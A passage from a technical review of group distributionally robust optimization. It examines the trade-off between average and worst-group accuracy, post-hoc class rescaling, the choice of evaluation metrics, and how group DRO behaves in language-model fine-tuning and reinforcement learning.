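| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8 (0.1) | 81.2 (0.1) | 81.4 (0.1) |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Whether group DRO is worth its cost depends on how often hard cases come up. Suppose that a share $s$ of test cases comes from each model's own worst group and the rest follow the usual mix. Let $c$ be the average accuracy that group DRO loses and $b$ the worst-group accuracy that it gains. The two models make equally many mistakes when

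$$(1-s)\,c = s\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{c}{c+b}.$$

| Dataset | Average lost, $c$ | Worst group gained, $b$ | Break-even share, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.0 | 41.1 | 2.0 / 43.1 = 4.6% |
| Waterbirds | 3.5 | 27.7 | 3.5 / 31.2 = 11.2% |
| MultiNLI | 1.4 | 11.3 | 1.4 / 12.7 = 11.0% |

Group DRO makes fewer mistakes above these shares. If the errors in the benchmark are independent, the break-even shares have standard errors of about 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1 points, not counting variation between training runs.

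The share $s$ comes on top of the hard cases already in the data. If the extra cases on CelebA are blond men, blond men would make up about 5.5% of all cases at the break-even point, compared with 0.9% of the training set.

The calculation assumes that each model's extra cases come from its own worst group, but the two models may have different worst groups. If all the extra cases come from the group on which ordinary training is least accurate, group DRO's accuracy on them is at least as high as its worst-group accuracy, so the true break-even share is no higher than the table gives. If they come from the group on which group DRO is least accurate, the share could be much higher, or group DRO's average accuracy might never match that of ordinary training.

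Accuracy within each group also has to stay the same, which is doubtful when the test data change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested existing methods on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the minority group, and most had notably lower worst-group accuracy there.

Comparing only ordinary training and group DRO can also miss a better choice. On Waterbirds, importance weighting is the best of the three methods between a share of 7% (1.9/26.2), where it overtakes ordinary training, and about 32% (1.6/5.0), where group DRO overtakes it. The 32% is very uncertain because it depends on a worst-group difference of 3.4 points with a standard error of 1.7. On CelebA and MultiNLI, importance weighting has no such range, because group DRO is at least as good on both measures.

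By the same arithmetic, the group adjustment on Waterbirds breaks even with unadjusted group DRO when hard cases make up 33% of all cases (2.9/8.8). Someone who tunes for worst-group accuracy alone will choose the adjustment even if hard cases are far rarer.

### Whether the trade-off is fixed

Rescaling a trained network's class scores can change the balance between average and worst-group accuracy without retraining. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply each class's score by a class-specific factor before picking the highest score. They choose the factors on a validation set with group labels. Trying many factors gives a curve of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy for the same network.

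A second version sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses a factor for each cluster. A new image gets the factor of its cluster. The next table gives both accuracies for the factors that maximize worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The networks were ResNet-18 on CelebA and ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

| Model | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
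|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.5 | 95.5 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary, one factor | 82.1 | 92.2 | 81.6 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary, factor per cluster | 87.2 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 93.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 |
| Group DRO, one factor | 89.7 | 93.7 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| Group DRO, factor per cluster | 90.0 | 93.5 | 90.8 | 96.0 |

On CelebA, a single factor raised worst-group accuracy by almost 48 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points. The ordinary network's main failure there is not recognizing blond men as blond, and raising the "blond" score corrects much of this. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only 5 points, because the two minority groups need opposite shifts. Using a separate factor for each cluster did much better, perhaps because the clusters roughly separate land from water backgrounds. If so, the method is similar to the separate thresholds of Menon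 and colleagues, but it doesn't require knowing the background of a new picture.

The main tables in Seo and Han list 82.8% worst-group accuracy and 95.8% average accuracy for ordinary training on CelebA, but each figure is for the rescaling factor that maximizes it. The tables can therefore give the impression that rescaling doesn't reduce average accuracy. At the factor that maximized average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 45.0%.

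On both datasets, group DRO without rescaling had an average accuracy 1.7 points higher than ordinary training with one rescaling factor per cluster, at similar worst-group accuracy. With three runs per method, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that rescaling moves a network along its trade-off curve between average and worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reaches a better curve.

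Seo and Han summarize each curve in one number, *robust coverage*. It is the area under the curve that plots, for each level of average accuracy, the best worst-group accuracy that rescaling can reach without falling below that level. With a single factor, ordinary training scored 83.0 on CelebA and 76.1 on Waterbirds, and group DRO scored 87.3 and 83.4. Just Train Twice scored only 77.3 on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy there before rescaling was more than twice that of ordinary training, but this was because it sat at a different point on a worse curve.

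Rescaling needs far fewer group labels than group DRO. On CelebA, a single factor chosen with a tenth of the validation set still gave 82.4% worst-group accuracy. With a hundredth of the set, the single factor gave 79.2%, but the standard deviation was 10 points. The version with clusters fell to 60.4% with the same amount of data.

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, found a similar contrast between the datasets. On CelebA, their rescaling raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 44.9% to 79.4% but lowered average accuracy by 4.7 points. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 77.1% with almost no loss of average accuracy. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% on CelebA and 89.9% on Waterbirds.

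A user can also adjust the balance by mixing two sets of network weights when running the model. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains the two sets together so that any mixture of them works. Mixing the weights of two separately trained networks failed, with a high error rate at an equal mixture.

In theory, there need not be a trade-off. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) plots each possible model by its expected loss on each group. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the models that cannot improve on one group without getting worse on another, and group DRO picks the point on it with the lowest worst-group loss. If a single model has the lowest possible loss on every group, the frontier is a single point. A classifier that recognized every bird by its shape would come close to being such a model on Waterbirds. With limited data, nobody can locate the frontier exactly. In *The Statistical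 Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) bound how far from it a designer may end up and find that limited data affects groups unequally.

Some measurements from 2026 show average and worst-group accuracy rising together. Feng and colleagues rank the parts of a picture's representation by relevance and, during training, swap the less relevant ones for parts from other pictures. Across four datasets, this raised mean accuracy, with groups weighted equally, from 71.7% to 80.4%, and worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 65.3%. Adding group DRO improved both further, to 81.4% and 68.0%. Adding deep feature reweighting instead raised worst-group accuracy to 69.6% but lowered the average to 78.4%. An equal-weighted average gives small groups much more influence than one weighted by their share of the training data, so it rises more easily along with worst-group accuracy.

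In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) keep an ordinarily trained network and add a small correction to its class scores. The correction can use only a few directions in the feature space, chosen using examples where the network gave the correct label a low probability. In a comparison without group labels, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Its average accuracy was 95.2%, about what ordinary training usually reaches.

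Published comparisons sometimes mix training-weighted averages with plain ones. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists average accuracies on Waterbirds of 84.1% for ordinary training and 93.5% for group DRO, which makes group DRO look about 9 points better. The 93.5% matches the training-weighted average in the benchmark by Sagawa and colleagues, where ordinary training scored 97.0%. The 84.1% is far too low for that weighting and is probably a plain average.

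### Whether average accuracy is the right yardstick

If a model is used on the same mix of cases as in its training data, average accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. A spurious feature is real evidence about the label in that setting, so removing it lowers accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that in overparameterized linear regression, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of the feature. It can also make the model rely more on other spurious features. They find that a form of self-training removes the feature without affecting overall accuracy.

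Average accuracy depends on group proportions that may mean little. Waterbirds was built with 95% of the birds on their usual background, and a different choice would have changed the measured drop in average accuracy from group DRO. Wei and colleagues averaged the same models' accuracy in two ways. Weighted by training proportions, group DRO was about 5 points less accurate than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 2.7 points less accurate on CelebA. With all groups weighted equally, it was 3.6 points more accurate on Waterbirds and 9.8 points more accurate on CelebA.

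Weighting groups equally is no less arbitrary, but the resulting average tends to agree with worst-group accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) finds that accuracy on a balanced test set and worst-group accuracy rise together, with no explicit trade-off.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that ordinary training is the wrong baseline when the groups' real proportions are known and differ from those in the training data. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of a hospital's training data but 30% of the patients the model will serve. A method meant to treat the groups fairly may seem to raise accuracy only because it gives the minority more weight, so they recommend comparing it with a model trained with a minority weight between 10% and 30%. A weight of 30% would match the patients but make the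 result depend more on a small sample, so the best weight moves toward 10% as the minority sample shrinks. The same problem affects the Waterbirds benchmark, where importance weighting can also achieve part of group DRO's gain over ordinary training.

Worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the model is equally good on all of them, as *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 100 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 76% with four groups and about 70% with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* suggests using the average accuracy of the few worst groups instead.

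The measure also depends on which groups are listed. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already solves the group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does. That higher loss may not show up in either the average or the result for the worst listed group.

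Some groups are harder for any model, for example because more of their labels are wrong. Group DRO may then reduce accuracy on other groups for a small gain on a group that can't improve much. *Maximin Relative Improvement* describes an alternative, minimax regret, which compares each group's loss with the lowest loss any model could achieve on that group.

Wei and colleagues offer a measure between the two extremes. Their *δ-worst accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all group proportions $q$ within a distance $\delta$ of some expected proportions $r$:

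$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q, r) \le \delta.$$

At $\delta = 0$ this is the average accuracy for the expected proportions, and at a large enough $\delta$ it is worst-group accuracy. They set $r$ to equal proportions, and on Waterbirds group DRO was ahead at every $\delta$ they tested, by 6.9 points at $\delta = 0.05$ and 19.2 in the worst case. If $r$ were set to the training proportions, ordinary training would be 5 points ahead at $\delta = 0$, and the choice between the methods would depend on how far the real proportions might drift from those in training.

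## Whether the condition applies to large language models

The zero-training-loss argument applies only to models that fit their training data almost perfectly in every group. A large language model is trained in several stages that differ in how often it sees the same example, so the argument can apply in some stages and not in others.

### Where the training loss can vanish

*Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. If each passage comes up only once, the model has had no chance to memorize it before its loss counts. The average loss on each new batch is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text from the same source, and the generalization gap is zero in expectation. The loss also has a floor, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. For text from group $g$,

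$$L_g(\theta) = H_g + D_g(\theta),$$

where $H_g$ is the entropy of the next token given the preceding text, and $D_g$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A perfect model would have $D_g = 0$ and still have a loss of $H_g$.

Repeating data makes memorization more likely, especially for small groups. If a small source gets a large share of a long training run, the model goes through it many times and could memorize it, even if it sees the rest of the data only once.

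*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on pairs of prompts and responses, often for a few epochs. The training loss can now approach zero in every group, unless the same prompt appears with different responses. A prompt may have other good answers, but once the model has memorized the one in the training set, that uncertainty no longer adds to the training loss.

Fine-tuning methods that train relatively few parameters do not rule this out. LoRA, for instance, freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. In the LoRA setup that Fodeh and colleagues used for Llama-3.2-3B, these matrices would have about nine million parameters if they cover all four attention projections in each layer, while the training set had 1,268 sentences.

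In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses and a reward scores them. GRPO, a common algorithm for training models to reason, compares several responses to the same prompt. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, start from this algorithm with four responses per prompt. Response $j$ with reward $r_j$ gets the *advantage*

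$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon},$$

and the update makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If all four responses are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all four are wrong. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of four equal rewards is $p^4 + (1-p)^4$, which is 12.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 81% at both $p = 0.95$ and $p = 0.05$.

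The learning signal fades on prompts the model has mastered, much as it does in a classifier at zero loss. But it fades just as much on prompts the model almost always fails, which are the ones group DRO would upweight. A large weight does not help there, because it multiplies an advantage of zero. This problem does not arise on Waterbirds, where a misclassified image always produces a gradient.

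### Groups with a loss that no model can remove

When the losses stay above zero, group DRO can act on the differences between groups. But it may prioritize the wrong group, because the group with the highest loss may just be the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest.

In this example, a model handles open-ended requests and arithmetic. Each open-ended request has eight equally likely replies, so the lowest possible loss is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, and the model's loss is 2.10. Each arithmetic problem has one right answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and the model's loss is 0.50. *Regret* is the loss minus the lowest possible loss. The last two columns show the group weights after 20 draws from each group with group DRO's exponential update, assuming equal starting weights, a step size of 0.1 and constant losses.

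| Group | Loss | Floor | Regret | Weight from loss | Weight from regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 2.10 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 96% | 28% |
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 4% | 72% |

Ordinary group DRO puts nearly all its weight on a group whose loss can fall by only 0.02. The arithmetic loss could also rise from 0.50 to 2.08 without worsening the best achievable value of the objective, because the worst-group loss can never fall below 2.08. At an arithmetic loss of 2.08, the model would give the right answer a probability of one in eight.

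Minimax regret replaces the objective with

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $L_g^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference loss for group $g$, ideally the lowest loss achievable on that group. Like Sagawa and colleagues' group adjustment, the reference loss changes only the group weights, so it can't help a model that has already fit all the training data.

Finding the reference loss is the hard part. One can train a separate model on each group, but its loss has to be measured on examples it did not train on. A model that had memorized its group would have a training loss of zero, and subtracting zero gives ordinary group DRO. With held-out data, a model trained on a small group of only 56 examples would probably do badly, and its high reference loss would make the group look as if it had little room to improve.

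Theory runs into the same floor. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study a single neuron with squared loss when some labels may be arbitrarily wrong. Let $w_*$ be the best neuron for the worst case and $\text{OPT}$ its loss on its own worst group. Their algorithm finds parameters $\hat w$ with

$$\|\hat w - w_*\|^2 \le C\,\text{OPT} + \epsilon$$

for some constant $C > 1$. Noisy labels in one group raise $\text{OPT}$ and so loosen the guarantee for every group. If the best neuron has a loss of 1 on a noisy group and 0.01 on a clean one, the bound depends on the 1. Cao and colleagues also report promising results on pretraining benchmarks for language models.

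### Fine-tuning on repeated examples

Testing whether group DRO needs strong regularization requires comparing it with ordinary training at more than one regularization strength or training length, so a gain at one setting is not enough. Of three 2026 studies that apply robust training to language models, only the April study by Fodeh and colleagues varies regularization.

The task is to label messages between patients and clinicians. The model marks a piece of text and assigns it one of nine codes, such as shared decision-making, and a more specific sub-code. The nine codes are the groups. Training lasts three epochs. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, and reweighting starts in the second for both standard group DRO and the paper's own method, STaR-DRO.

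STaR-DRO smooths each group's loss over time and divides it by the average across the groups in the batch. This matters for the argument from zero loss because losses of 0.002 and 0.001 now produce the same signal as losses of 2 and 1, so the group weights can keep changing as the losses shrink. However, the division does not stop the gradients from shrinking.

The method also never lowers a group's weight. With $G$ groups and an internal weight $q_g$ for each, the factor applied to the loss is

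$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{\max(0,\ Gq_g - 1)}{G-1}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

With nine groups, $U = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, a group with $q_g = 0.2$ gets a factor of about 2.6, and any group with $q_g$ at or below 1/9 keeps a factor of 1. The next table gives the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the codes, in percent.

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
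| 1B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3B | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8B | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70B | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO hurt the three smaller models, but on the 3B model it lowered the average of the nine groups' validation losses from 0.328 to 0.301. STaR-DRO lowered it to 0.293. The loss covers every output token, including punctuation and formatting, so it can fall while the choice of code gets worse. Fodeh and colleagues removed three components of STaR-DRO, one at a time. Removing the division by the batch average raised the average group loss the most, to 0.319, so that step seems to matter.

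Frequent groups were harder than rare ones in this task, with validation losses averaging 0.358 and 0.313 after ordinary fine-tuning of the 3B model. At least some of the loss on one of the two most common codes, which covers how patients take part in their care, was not due to ambiguous labels that no model could predict well. STaR-DRO cut the 70B model's loss on that code by about half, from 0.496 to 0.247.

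Fodeh and colleagues treat weight decay as part of the robustness method. They reason that extra weight on a hard group may only help the model memorize that group's examples unless something restrains it. Raising the decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068, and narrowed the range across groups from about 0.12 to 0.08. This is a reduction of a third, though they describe it as roughly halving the spread.

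Weight decay itself seems unlikely to have caused these gains. Three epochs over 1,268 sentences in batches of three take about 1,270 steps, and the learning rate peaks at 0.0002 and then declines. At those default settings, a decay of 0.1 would by itself shrink the trained parameters by about 1.3% over the run, and a decay of 0.01 by about 0.13%. Chance differences between two runs could also move all nine groups in the same direction. The comparison covers only STaR-DRO, so it can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have gained just as much.

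The study does not compare different training lengths either. Sagawa and colleagues counted three epochs as early stopping for BERT, so these models may have met the condition from the start. Separately, delaying the reweighting could make it less effective if weights matter most early in training, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis found for rare classes. Fodeh and colleagues note that reweighting that is too weak or starts too late leaves the group weights nearly equal.

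### Reinforcement learning on repeated prompts

In the January study, Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 14,100 mathematics problems. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts the problems into ten bins by how often the model has recently solved them. These groups are not fixed, because a problem changes bins as the model improves. The method then multiplies the advantages in each bin by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's smoothed loss.

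A second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many responses the model writes for each problem instead of changing the weights, and keeps the average at four. According to the theory behind it, the number of responses should grow with the square root of the variance of the gradient. If half the problems have four times the variance of the other half, the high-variance problems should get about 5.3 responses each and the others about 2.7.

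The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight responses was correct.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These gains of 5 to 7 points are averages over benchmarks and don't measure worst-group accuracy. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

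It is doubtful that Prompt-GDRO is worst-group training. For much of training, its weights favored problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem in the data, a region Panaganti and colleagues call the learnable frontier. Part of the reason may be the loss they use. The four advantages for a problem always sum to zero, so until the model changes after writing the responses, the main term of the loss averages to zero whether one response was correct or three, leaving only a penalty for moving away from the original model. A bin's loss is therefore not its failure rate, and the method may be closer to regret-based training, with the effort going to problems where progress is possible.

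The responses are new each time, but 1,000 steps with 256 problems each would visit every problem about 18 times, so a model could memorize the answers to particular problems. The penalty for moving away from the original model, which has a strength of 0.001 in these experiments, is a form of regularization. Panaganti and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run for all three methods, which is a form of early stopping. Their comparisons vary the weighting and the number of responses, but not the strength of the penalty or the length of training, so we can't tell from the gains whether robust training depended on either. Rollout-GDRO did about as well without reweighting anything, which is a reason not to credit the gains to a worst-group objective.

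### A single pass over fresh examples

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong et al., 2026) uses each training example only once, because its theory requires each batch to give an unbiased estimate of the loss on its data source.

The regret in the title is not the kind that subtracts a different reference for each group. Over $T$ steps it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k L_k(\theta_t)\ -\ T \max_k L_k(\theta^*),$$

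where $k$ runs over the data sources and $\theta^*$ is the best model for the worst source. The subtracted term is the same for all sources, so it has no effect on which one counts as worst. The algorithm, DUCB-OGD, estimates each source's current loss from recent batches and adds a bonus that grows while a source goes unsampled. It then favors the source with the highest total. A source with a high floor would attract extra training here just as in ordinary group DRO.

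The method tracks the worst source, which switched on average about 41 times per 1,000 steps during supervised fine-tuning and about 20 times during reinforcement learning. The guarantee assumes convex losses, and its bound on the average regret per step shrinks only like $(K/T)^{1/4}$ for $K$ sources and $T$ steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

Zang and colleagues tested the algorithm on supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the average weights sources equally.

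| Training | Model | Worst source, uniform sampling | Worst source, DUCB-OGD | Average, uniform sampling | Average, DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Supervised | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preferences | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
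| Reinforcement, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

Accuracy on the worst source rose in all six cases, but some of the test sets look small. The percentages in the last row are consistent with a source of 86 test questions, so the 7-point gain would be six more correct answers. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 512 questions and a gain of seven correct answers. The best-supported result is for preferences with Qwen2.5-3B, where three matched pairs of runs gave a mean gain of 2.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0.

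These results suggest that group weighting can help a language model without heavy weight decay when no example repeats. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' findings, because in a single pass the model has not already fit an example when its loss is computed, and early stopping is largely meant to limit the same kind of fitting. But Zang and colleagues did not vary regularization or training length. Repeating the comparison for several epochs on a smaller dataset would show whether the advantage over uniform sampling fades as the model starts to memorize the training examples.

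The preference experiments do include a method based on actual regret, AutoMixAlign (2025), which trains a specialist model for each source and uses the loss in excess of the specialist's. The better of its two versions reached 80.3% on the worst source with Qwen2.5-3B and 77.4% with Llama-3.2-3B. DUCB-OGD, which uses the raw loss, reached 79.3% and 77.4%, so subtracting a reference made little difference on these sources. A fixed mixture, with weights set in advance from rough estimates of the specialists' losses, scored 75.0% with Qwen2.5-3B, below uniform sampling, but 80.2% with Llama-3.2-3B, above all the adaptive methods.
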